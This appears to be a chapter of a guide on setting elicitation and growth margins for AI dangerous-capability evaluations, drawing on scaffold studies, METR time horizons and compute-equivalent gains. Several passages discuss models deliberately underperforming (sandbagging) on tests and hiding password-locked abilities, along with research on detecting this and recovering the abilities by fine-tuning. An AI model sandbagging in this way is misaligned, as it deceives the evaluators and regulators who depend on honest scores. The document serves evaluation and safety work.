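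*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models.

Two of the scaffolds show the pattern clearly. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting, while the planner-executor makes it write a full plan before it gets any tools. On the harder tasks, among attempts that finished, switching from ReAct to the planner-executor lowered the success rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 31.5% to 25.4% but raised that of Opus from 56.0% to 82.4%.

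These figures can replace the invented ones. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so multiplying odds (successes per failure) makes more sense than multiplying percentages. Starting from Haiku with ReAct, multiplying the two separate gains predicts 49% for Opus with the planner-executor, while taking the larger gain for each source predicts 96%. The measured figure was 82%.

Software faults weaken the comparison because they ended about a fifth of the Opus attempts with the planner-executor, but Opus still gains and Haiku still loses if those attempts count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also came with different tools, which may explain part of the effect. But the planner-executor shares its tools with the third scaffold, in which the model plans, acts and then rates its own work. Switching from that scaffold to the planner-executor lowered Haiku's score by about 27 percentage points and Opus's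 by about 2. Haiku and Opus are also models of different sizes that were available at the same time, so the results show that interactions can be large, but not how large they would be when a model is replaced by its successor.

The interaction can also make the combined gain smaller than the product of the separate gains. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the best scaffold raised a score from 0.489 to 0.912. The benefit was smaller for stronger target models because they made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct. Starace found something similar on the easier GAIA tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. If the new model in the table reached only 12 hours with the new scaffolding, the true factor would be 2.4, but multiplying the separate gains would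 give 3.2.

Shrinking gains from scaffolding on an easy test are weak evidence about dangerous tasks, though, because a model that already solves 83% of the test has little room to improve, however much a better scaffold would help with harder work. An evaluator concerned with long, difficult tasks should not assume that scaffolding will matter less for the next model.

Filling in all four cells requires an experiment that varies the model and the scaffold independently. Starace's does, and so does Corral, a test framework in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). Adding tasks is no substitute for adding scaffolds. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

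V(model) / [V(model) + V(fit) / n]

Here V(model) is the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models, V(fit) is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks does not reduce V(fit) / n. In their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. On every benchmark, absolute scores, which an evaluator compares with a threshold, were less reliable than rankings.

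### A fixed order or an average over orders

The stepwise formula needs no extra term for an interaction, because the order of the steps determines which factor includes it. In the invented example, the factors are 1.6 and 2.5 if the scaffolding changes first, and 2.0 and 2.0 if the model changes first. Both products are 4.0. The mistakes come from mixing the orders, with each team measuring its gain as if its own change came first.

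*Shapley averaging*, a method from game theory, avoids choosing an order. It works out each source's contribution in every possible order and takes the average. For factors that multiply, the right average is the geometric mean:

- Scaffolding: √(1.6 × 2.0) ≈ 1.79
- Model: √(2.5 × 2.0) ≈ 2.24

The product is again 4.0, with the interaction split equally between the two sources.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses this method to divide the improvement between pairs of image-recognition models among better algorithms, more computation and more data. With three sources, there are six orders to average over. For most pairs, algorithms accounted for about 25% to 70% of the improvement.

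*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a different method to divide the gain from stacked improvements in training methods. It scales down the total to account for measured interactions, then divides it in proportion to the logarithms of the separate gains. In the invented example, where the total is 4.0, this rule gives about 1.75 for the scaffolding and 2.28 for the model, close to the Shapley figures. The paper also attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, so scaffolds are not the only improvements that interact with scale.

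For a comparison with a threshold, a fixed order with elicitation first is usually better than Shapley averaging because each intermediate result describes a system that could exist. After the first step, the old model with the new scaffolding has a horizon of 8 hours, which an evaluator can check as soon as the scaffolding exists. The Shapley factor would put the old model at 5 × 1.79, or about 8.9 hours, which is not the horizon of any system in the table. Shapley averaging also needs all four cells, while a fixed order needs only the three along its path.

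Shapley averaging is better for questions of credit, where no order is more natural than another and all the combinations are available. For example, a developer might want to know how much of last year's progress came from its scaffolding team and how much from its training team. With a fixed order, whichever team came last would get credit for the whole interaction between their work.

If elicitation is counted first, forecasters have to estimate how much better the successor will be when both models use the later techniques. In the example, this is 2.5. If they compare the two models with the old scaffolding instead, their estimate will be 2.0, and the combined margin will fall back to 3.2.

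### Which steps a decision needs

A developer needs the third step only when deciding whether to train, keep or release B. A developer that keeps model A in service for six months can leave out the successor and stop at C(A, e2), as under METR's protocol. One that will use A for one more week with known techniques can stop at C(A, e1), which is 7.5 hours.

Changing the elicitation first matters here too. In the two-by-two example, the old model reaches 8 hours with the new scaffolding. An evaluator who changed the model first would have recorded a scaffolding gain of 2.0, and might estimate that the old model reaches 10 hours.

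The evaluator has to redo the steps when one of the fixed points changes. Under the EU Code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, user access, computation per task or the tools a model can use. Most of these correspond to a change in the formula. For example, if a developer starts letting customers fine-tune A, the list of actors grows and both e1 and e2 may rise. The Code also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by their existing ones. That estimate concerns future models, so it belongs with the third step.

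### Rules for awkward sources

**Fine-tuning by the developer or by a thief.** These are usually alternatives. Suppose fine-tuning by the developer would lengthen A's horizon by a factor of 1.15, and fine-tuning by a thief with fewer scruples about what the model learns would lengthen it by 1.25. They would be working on separate copies, so no copy gets both gains, and the evaluator should use 1.25 instead of multiplying the two factors to get 1.44. But if the thief steals a copy that the developer has already fine-tuned, the evaluator should multiply 1.15 by the gain from further training on that copy. If that gain is 1.1, the total is about 1.27.

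A thief may also have better access to the model than the evaluators. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training, and thought full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results. A factor measured through such a service therefore doesn't reliably show what a thief could do.

**Two scaffolds for the same job** are also alternatives, but counting only the larger gain can underestimate the extra capability. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best one solved 147, and the five between them solved 184, about 25% more. An actor can get the benefit of all five only if they can tell which answers are right. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attack worked, so for that threat the evaluator should use the combined result. Someone who can't check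 the answers may do no better than the best single scaffold.

**More computation per task.** The evaluator compares the computation used in the test with the amount the actors could afford. If scores had levelled off by the end of the test budget, as they did in METR's early experiments at 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task, the evaluator adds nothing for now. If scores were still rising, the evaluator counts the extra computation that actors can afford today under unused techniques, and any more that becomes affordable by the end date under later techniques. A plateau for A doesn't guarantee one for B. Stelling and colleagues point out that improvements after training scale much further in reasoning models, because developers can often raise these models' capabilities by giving them more computation per task.

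**New tools.** A tool's release date usually determines whether its gain belongs with unused or later techniques. The classification is harder when the tool is another AI model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a strong model wrote the scaffold in advance and the weaker model then did the tasks. Such a gain belongs with later techniques, because A still does the work. Progress in new models can reach an old one this way, so a developer that keeps A in service can leave out successor gains, but not gains from better scaffolds that successors may write. If A can call B while it works, the system includes B, and the decision does need the third step.

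A model may deliberately underperform on a test. Barnett and Thiergart list this among the reasons why elicitation can fail, and the EU Code asks developers to minimise deception by the model during evaluation. Deliberate underperformance shouldn't get a routine multiplier. The other factors describe gains from better techniques, but if a model is hiding an ability, it could be hiding almost any amount, so the starting figure of 5 hours is meaningless. The evaluator should require separate evidence that the model isn't deliberately underperforming before using the score. If fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability, the evaluator should measure the score again and start from the new figure. The new score already includes the gain from that fine-tuning, so keeping it in the elicitation margin would count it twice.

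### A filled source table

The table below covers a decision to train B and keep its weights for six months. A's measured horizon is 5 hours, and the threshold is 30 hours. The actors are the developer's staff and someone who steals the weights.

| Source | Step | Factor | Margin that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scaffolds and tools not used in the test | e0 to e1 | 1.2 | Elicitation |
| Known fine-tuning methods (developer 1.15, thief 1.25; the larger counts) | e0 to e1 | 1.25 | Elicitation |
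| More computation per task with known techniques (scores had levelled off) | e0 to e1 | 1.0 | Elicitation |
| New scaffolds and tools, with any extra computation they can use | e1 to e2 | 1.28 | Growth |
| New fine-tuning methods | e1 to e2 | 1.25 | Growth |
| Successor, compared with A when both use later techniques | A to B | 2.0 | Growth |
| Deliberate underperformance | none | none | Condition for using the score |
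| **Total** | | **4.8** | **Elicitation 1.5, growth 3.2** |

The result is 24 hours, below the threshold. The handover point is C(A, e1), so all later techniques are in the growth margin.

Rows within a step can interact, as the steps can. Fine-tuning may teach a model to use a new tool properly, so the two together may increase capability by more than the product of their separate gains. The evaluator should therefore measure or estimate each row with the rows above it already in place. For example, the 1.25 for known fine-tuning is the gain for a model that already has the better scaffolds.

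A row with a factor of 1.0 is worth keeping because, unlike a blank, it shows reviewers that someone considered the source and found nothing to add.

### Sources that no margin carries

Dividing the work between two teams can also leave a source out of both margins. Suppose the elicitation team allows only for techniques that exist today and stops at C(A, e1). The forecasting team assumes that the elicitation team has accounted for scaffolding, so it starts from C(A, e2) and estimates how B will compare with A. Neither margin then includes the increase from C(A, e1) to C(A, e2). The margins are 1.5 and 2.0, and the total is 15 hours instead of 24. Both teams can defend their figures, as they could in the double count, but this error is dangerous because the total understates possible capability.

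To find such gaps, the evaluator can list the test setup beside the setup expected on the end date, covering the weights, further training, scaffold, tools, computation per task, number of attempts, refusals and any other models the system can call. Each difference needs a row in the source table. For the successor, Barnett and Thiergart warn against tracking only training compute. Architecture, data quality, training setup and other algorithmic changes also affect what a future model can do. They need no separate rows if the successor factor comes from a forecast that already includes them, but a factor based on compute alone would leave them out.

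The 10% test for double counting also works here. If raising the estimate for one source by 10% doesn't change the total, no margin includes that source.

Neither check will find an interaction that everyone has overlooked, because each source will still have a row and each row will still affect the total. To look for one, someone who hasn't seen the table should estimate C(B, e2) directly. If the direct estimate is 30 hours and the table gives 24, the evaluator has to explain the ratio of 1.25. The estimators may simply disagree about one of the factors, or the forecasters may have compared A and B with today's scaffolding, when B will gain more than A from future scaffolding.

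## Estimating the elicitation margin from tests on a fixed model

The elicitation margin is the easier of the two to measure because an evaluator can test the same model twice. If the weights stay the same and only the prompts, tools, scaffold or computation per task change, any difference in score beyond chance comes from elicitation, not from successor gains. In the source table's notation, the tests give C(A, e0) and C(A, e1), and their ratio is the factor for unused techniques.

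Keeping the model fixed takes some care. Different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. One provider may allow less text per request, or store the weights at lower precision to save money. An evaluator who ran the baseline in March through one provider and a better scaffold in May through another may have compared two different systems. It is safest to rerun the baseline alongside the new setup. Grading has to stay the same too, although the Network accepts different prompts and settings when the aim is to find a model's best performance.

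Tuning on the test tasks also creates false gains. A team that tries thirty prompts and reports the best result on the same tasks has partly selected for luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that leaves at most 60 for the final score. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval on 60 tasks is about 13 percentage points in either direction, which could hide a useful gain. The Network adds that a team with very many tasks can tune on a smaller share.

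### Separating unused from later techniques by date

An experiment on the test date can use only techniques that already exist, so any gain it finds counts toward the factor for unused techniques. Evaluators can measure the effect of later techniques by retesting an older model. Suppose a model scored 2 hours when evaluators first tested it a year ago. With the best techniques of that time, properly tuned, it reaches 2.6 hours, and with today's techniques it reaches 4.4. The factor for unused techniques was 1.3 (2.6 ÷ 2). The factor for later techniques was about 1.7 over the year (4.4 ÷ 2.6), or 1.3 over six months if progress was steady. These numbers are invented, but a developer that keeps its old models and scaffolds could obtain real ones with little effort.

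The relevant date is when the actors named in the decision could first have used the technique. A developer's staff can use a private fine-tuning method as soon as it works, but outsiders may not have it until somebody publishes or rediscovers it. Using an old technique more skillfully or with more effort doesn't change its date. If a team in June gets 20% better performance from a scaffold published in January by writing better prompts for it, the gain belongs under unused techniques for a test in March, even though nobody had achieved it by then.

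The Network already asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and how each change affected results. If evaluators also recorded when each technique became available, a reviewer could separate the two sources without repeating the experiment.

### METR's experiment on GPT-4

The clearest early measurement comes from METR's GPT-4 experiments of 2024, which used 195 tasks. The tasks came from 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, and questions that required web research. METR had kept all of them out of its agent development. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

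| Model and agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simplest agent | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023 version), simplest agent | 30% ± 6 |
| The same June 2023 model, METR's most elaborate agent | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved the score about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a model that rated possible actions added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

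To include these gains in a margin, we have to convert them to factors, which again means working with odds instead of percentages. As a rough illustration, we can treat all the tasks as equally hard and assume that the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. An improvement that multiplies the odds by some factor then multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. OpenAI's post-training multiplied the odds by about 8.1, and METR's agent work multiplied them by about 1.4.

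An evaluator testing a post-trained model should use only a factor like the 1.4, because the score already includes the first gain. Using the whole range from 5% to 38% gives a factor of about 11.6, which would raise a measured horizon of 5 hours to 58 hours instead of about 7. The larger factor would be appropriate only if the evaluator had tested the model before post-training. Developers sometimes do this to get an early warning, although *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice, says some benchmarks may not be informative at that stage.

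Treating the two confidence intervals as independent gives a gain of between about zero and 16 points, which corresponds to a second factor between 1.0 and about 2.0. Pairing results on the same tasks might narrow this range. An evaluator should use the range in later calculations instead of setting the factor to 1.0 because the gain wasn't statistically significant.

METR gave reasons why its figures could be too high or too low. It had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could partly solve them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version before post-training, so the measured gain from post-training may be too large. But OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 more for tasks like these than for dangerous ones, so easy improvements might remain on dangerous tasks. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning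 on human demonstrations, and expected substantial room for improvement.

The numbers are out of date because GPT-4 is far weaker than the models evaluators test now, and developers now put much more work into training models as agents. The distinction between gains already included in the score and gains not yet included still applies to any model.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Experiments on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 8 points on one test may mean more than 20 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. They ask how much more training compute would have improved the score by the same amount:

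1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is a mathematics benchmark on which a second model picks the best of many proposed solutions. Training this second model with feedback on every reasoning step, rather than only on the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

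Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers rather than running experiments. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
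| Fine-tuning the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1x |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80x |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200x |

An evaluator can't multiply the gains in the rows to get a total. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several techniques on the same task is much smaller than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to check. In one case they cite, adding six techniques one after another to a code-writing model raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, and the rate fell slightly after three of the additions.

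The gain also depends heavily on the test. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers improved results on one set of maths problems as much as using about 5 times the training compute would. On a harder set, the same method gave an estimate of about 1,700 times. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge figure may mean only that extra training compute does little for that test. They also warn against comparing an agent with a raw model that has no way to run code or browse the web, since no amount of training compute would let the raw model do either. The agent in the table avoids part of this problem because the benchmark requires only short programs.

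Compute-equivalent gains are especially easy to double count because growth margins may use the same unit. Suppose a developer forecasts that its effective compute will grow 8x by the next test, 4x from more training compute and 2x from a better fine-tuning method. Its elicitation team has tried the same method on the current model and reports a compute-equivalent gain of 2x. The correct total is 8x, because the forecast already includes the fine-tuning method. Multiplying the two figures to get 16x would count the method twice, and the error is easy to miss because both figures are in units of compute.

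The evaluator therefore has to know how the developer measured effective compute. If the developer compared finished models, the growth figure already includes better fine-tuning, and the evaluator has to remove the elicitation team's factor of 2 from one margin. If the developer compared models before fine-tuning, as Anthropic's version 2.2 specified, the growth figure excludes fine-tuning, and the evaluator can multiply it by the factor of 2.

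A similar overlap can arise without any conversion into compute. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments are promising for forecasting, with today's best elicited score as a proxy for where model capabilities may head. Suppose forecasters predict that model B, the successor to model A, will score as well with a simple scaffold as A does with an elaborate one. This prediction may hold partly because developers train B to do what the elaborate scaffold did for A. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and reasoning models now do it without being asked. If they do train B this way, the elaborate scaffold will add less to B than it added to A, and an evaluator who multiplies the forecast by A's full elicitation gain will count part of that gain twice.

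### Scaffold comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the largest recent figure for the gain from scaffolding. It tracks how the strongest model in a simple scaffold and the strongest agent built at the time performed on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, the newest model in a simple scaffold had not matched the best agent of the previous generation.

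The best agent on a given date may have used a different model from the one in the simple scaffold, so this comparison doesn't strictly hold the model fixed. Building a good scaffold for a new model also takes time, so the gap may partly depend on how recently the latest model came out. The two trends have since started to converge, and the Institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders haven't caught up. The 40% shows how much a test with a minimal scaffold can miss, but an evaluator shouldn't copy it into a margin today.

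METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) matches the formula more closely. Readers had often asked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated what models could do in the coding agents Anthropic and OpenAI had built for them. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own simple ReAct scaffold. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in which copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before each step.

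Neither commercial agent, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by its limit of 8 million tokens per task, so METR repeated that test with 32 million. Preliminary results showed almost no change in the time horizon.

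Those percentages show how often one scaffold beat the other, but not by how much, so an evaluator can't use them directly as a factor. To set a margin, the evaluator needs the ratio of the two horizons and its confidence interval. If the interval ran from 0.7 to 1.4, for example, one scaffold could still have a 40% longer horizon even if each won about half the time. METR also thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might make the commercial agents moderately better. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work much better with Codex, although it doubted that using this version would more than double the horizon.

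Some evidence suggests that the choice of coding agent often has little effect on success rates but a large effect on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares several agents on the same two models. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between agents, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. An actor with a tight budget might therefore get much less out of one agent than another. An evaluator who caps tokens should check whether the cap stops the agent that uses more tokens before it finishes.

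Together with METR's results, this suggests a small factor for swapping one competent coding scaffold for another, perhaps 1.0 to 1.3 as a starting guess. That range doesn't apply to other kinds of work, such as Starace's harder web-browsing tasks, where the choice of scaffold mattered much more.

The elicitation margin is also harder to measure on newer models. In a reply to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone on METR's side of the discussion agreed that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is too long for METR's tasks to measure accurately. As with the easier GAIA tasks, two scaffolds may then get similar scores only because the test is too easy, so evaluating such models requires harder tasks.

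### Recovering abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Scaffold comparisons don't show how much ability a test has missed, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They can then measure the full score with the password and see which techniques recover it without the password.

*The Elicitation Game* reports that prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even in models that the researchers had made harder to unlock. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on those models. Combining techniques also seemed to help. A factor based on prompts alone could therefore be far too low for the long technical tasks that matter most for safety policies.

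*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities worth at least 10 percentage points on some test, and a second team had to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

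For setting a margin, though, the training worked better than those results suggest. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which confused the team trying to tell the two groups apart, but an evaluator who only wants the right starting score doesn't need to know why the score rose.

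The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably recover the hidden abilities. Both models that hid abilities were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for reasons of its own. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, so someone evaluating the strongest model available would have to write them by hand or find another source. The experiments support fine-tuning before a dangerous-capability test, but they don't provide a factor for the elicitation margin of frontier models.

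### Failures already scored as successes

METR has proposed a shortcut for evaluators who don't have time to fix everything that goes wrong in a test. It aims to estimate what moderate effort would achieve. The evaluators improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, run it on the test tasks, read the failed attempts, and sort them into three categories. The last column below is an inference from METR's rules.

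| Type of failure | Examples | Treatment in the final test | Left for the elicitation margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | Refusing; waiting for a user to reply; a fault in the scoring program | Fix and rerun, correct the mistake and continue, or count as a success | Nothing |
| Real: no obvious fix | Misunderstanding a difficult concept; losing track of earlier information | Leave as a failure, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks | Gains that another team might find |
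| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may harm others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Fix it as if it were spurious, or leave it after working on it in practice | Nothing if fixed; otherwise, gains from adapting the agent to one task |

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It succeeds in 40, fails in 15 for spurious reasons, and fails in 45 for real ones. The evaluators count the spurious failures as successes and report 55. A colleague remembers that fixing refusals and software faults used to improve scores by a factor of 1.375 (55 ÷ 40), and multiplies the 55 by this factor as an elicitation margin. This counts the same 15 attempts twice and raises the result to about 76 successes, although nobody has found a way to turn any of the 45 real failures into successes.

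Even 55 may be too high, because an attempt that ended in a refusal might have failed later for another reason. Among the 85 attempts without a spurious problem, 40 succeeded, or 47%. If the other 15 would have succeeded at the same rate, fixing and rerunning them would produce about 7 more successes, for a total of 47. Counting all 15 as successes adds another 8, so the score of 55 already includes a small safety margin. Before accepting another allowance for reliability, a reviewer should ask whether the evaluators reran the 15 attempts or counted them all as successes.

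The margin can include an allowance for easy fixes if the score doesn't already reflect them. In METR's tests of commercial agents, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those attempts, so a later allowance for that fault would count it twice. METR also noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often addressed a user who wasn't there, and that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan to the end. It reported these as impressions and did not describe correcting the scores for them. If these habits made the agents fail any tasks, the scores still include those failures, and the margin can allow for them.

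METR describes the categories as reasoned guesses. It had not confirmed by experiment that the failures fall into these groups or respond to fixes as expected. Which failures count as spurious rather than real also changes as techniques improve, because a memory problem with no obvious fix one year may need only a standard tool the next. That gain comes from a later technique, so an allowance for it doesn't duplicate the corrections made on the test date.

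### What a failed attempt can rule out

A competent team's failure to get more out of a model is mostly evidence about that team's methods. More elaborate software doesn't necessarily help. In METR's 2024 experiment, two public agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. A team that had tried only those two might have concluded that scaffolding doesn't improve performance.

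Redwood Research suggests comparing the evaluators with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors may be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, so if the team fails to elicit a dangerous capability, that is good evidence that the terrorists would fail too. If the public later develops better scaffolds, the contractors can read the same publications and test again. The argument doesn't work for models with published weights, which anyone can modify.

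Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full ability because it teaches the model to work like a person. Redwood Research reports that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better.

The best result an evaluation team achieves is a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model scores 5 hours in the standard test and 6.5 hours after a month of extra work, and the evaluators judge that a well-funded thief could reach 7.5. They can report 5 hours with an elicitation factor of 1.5, or 6.5 hours with a factor of about 1.15. Reporting 6.5 hours with the old factor of 1.5 would give 9.75 hours and count the gain from the month's work twice. The increase from 5 to 6.5 hours was measured in an experiment that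 others can repeat. The last hour is a judgment about people who haven't tried yet, so the evaluators should justify it separately.

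## Estimating the growth margin from trends that already include better elicitation

Forecasters usually estimate a growth margin by plotting the scores of successive models against their release dates, fitting a line, and extending it to the end of the period the decision covers. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times in six months, which is a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83.

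Each score on the chart came from a model run with a particular scaffold, fine-tuning and compute limit, all of which changed over the years. Suppose that later techniques account for a factor of 1.6 in the 2.83 growth every six months, and new models for the remaining 1.77 (2.83 ÷ 1.6). An evaluator who multiplies 2.83 by a further 1.6 for better scaffolding counts those techniques twice and gets 4.53, as if horizons doubled every 2.8 months. With a measured horizon of 5 hours and the usual factor of 1.5 for unused techniques, this raises the estimate from about 21 hours to 34, above the 30-hour threshold in the running example.

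Whether the extra 1.6 is a mistake depends on how the evaluators made the chart. If they had run every model in one old scaffold, the line would show growth of only about 1.77 times (ignoring interactions), or a doubling every 7.3 months. They would then need to multiply by 1.6 to get 2.83.

### The share of capability that a test brings out

A simple model helps to tell these situations apart:

Measured score = true capability × share elicited

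True capability here means the best that the named actors could get from the newest model with the techniques available on that date. In the running example, the test shows 5 hours out of a possible 7.5, so the share is two-thirds. Growth multiplies in the same way:

Growth in measured score = growth in true capability × growth in share

A chart of scores shows only the left side. The table below gives three invented histories that would look identical on the chart. In each, the measured score grew by 2.83 over the past six months and the share is now two-thirds. The last column assumes true capability keeps growing at its past rate.

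| Share over the past six months | Growth in true capability | True capability in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 67% | 2.83 | 21.2 hours |
| Rising from 53% to 67% | 2.26 | 17.0 hours |
| Falling from 83% to 67% | 3.54 | 26.5 hours |

Evaluators who capture a constant share of capability have improved their techniques as fast as everyone else, rather than keeping the same scaffold. The trend in their scores then gives the right growth, including growth from later techniques. Today's shortfall still needs its own factor of 1.5, because if each past score missed a third of the capability, a score extrapolated from them will also miss a third. The evaluator can therefore multiply 5 × 1.5 × 2.83 without counting anything twice.

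If the share is rising, the evaluators have been catching up, and the trend already contains their progress. Should this continue, the test in six months will show 14.1 hours and bring out 83% of what the model can do. The shortfall will have shrunk from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2. There are two correct calculations:

- Today's score, today's shortfall and true growth: 5 × 1.5 × 2.26 = 17.0 hours.
- The projected score and the shortfall on the end date: 14.1 × 1.2 = 17.0 hours.

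An evaluator who multiplies the projected score by today's shortfall gets 14.1 × 1.5, or 21.2 hours, which counts the improvement in elicitation twice. The share of true capability that evaluations measure also can't keep rising indefinitely. At this rate it would reach 100% in about 11 months, after which measured scores would grow more slowly even though true capability was growing as fast as before.

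If the share is decreasing, the tests are falling behind the state of the art and the trend understates growth, so multiplying 2.83 by 1.5 is not cautious enough.

To find out which case applies, the evaluator needs the share at two dates. In the earlier example of retesting an old model, the model scored 2 hours a year ago but could have reached 2.6 with the techniques of the time, so the share was 77%. If today's model scores 5 hours but could reach 7.5, the share has fallen to 67%, and the measured 2.5-fold growth over the year understates the true growth, which is about 2.9-fold.

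Real measurements of this kind seem to be rare. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) projects METR's original seven-month doubling time to 2030 to estimate how late evaluators on a tight budget would notice that a model had crossed a threshold, but it leaves how elicitation bias varies with research time to future work. Without that measurement, an evaluator has to judge the share from how each series was put together.

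### METR's time horizons

METR adapts its elicitation to each model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it chooses a scaffold using a small set of development tasks and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before the main test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. The slope of the time-horizon trend therefore reflects new models, their developers' post-training, and METR's own progress at elicitation. For example, METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and later used it for GPT-5.

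The slope also depends on whether the evaluators reran old models with new scaffolding. If they rerun every model with today's best techniques, the old scores rise, the line flattens, and the slope no longer includes gains from later techniques. In the source table's notation, the chart then compares C(B, e2) with C(A, e2), which gives only the successor factor. The slope of the same chart can therefore measure different things in different editions.

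METR (2026) reran some models in January 2026 for Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its series. It enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed. METR made new estimates for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available or had been far behind the best models of their time. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, so the long-run trend combines their old estimates with the new ones.

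This rerun doesn't seem to have removed better elicitation from the slope. The estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. It also compared five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which suggests some sensitivity to the scaffold, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was longer in Inspect (164 minutes against 122). On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in both systems.

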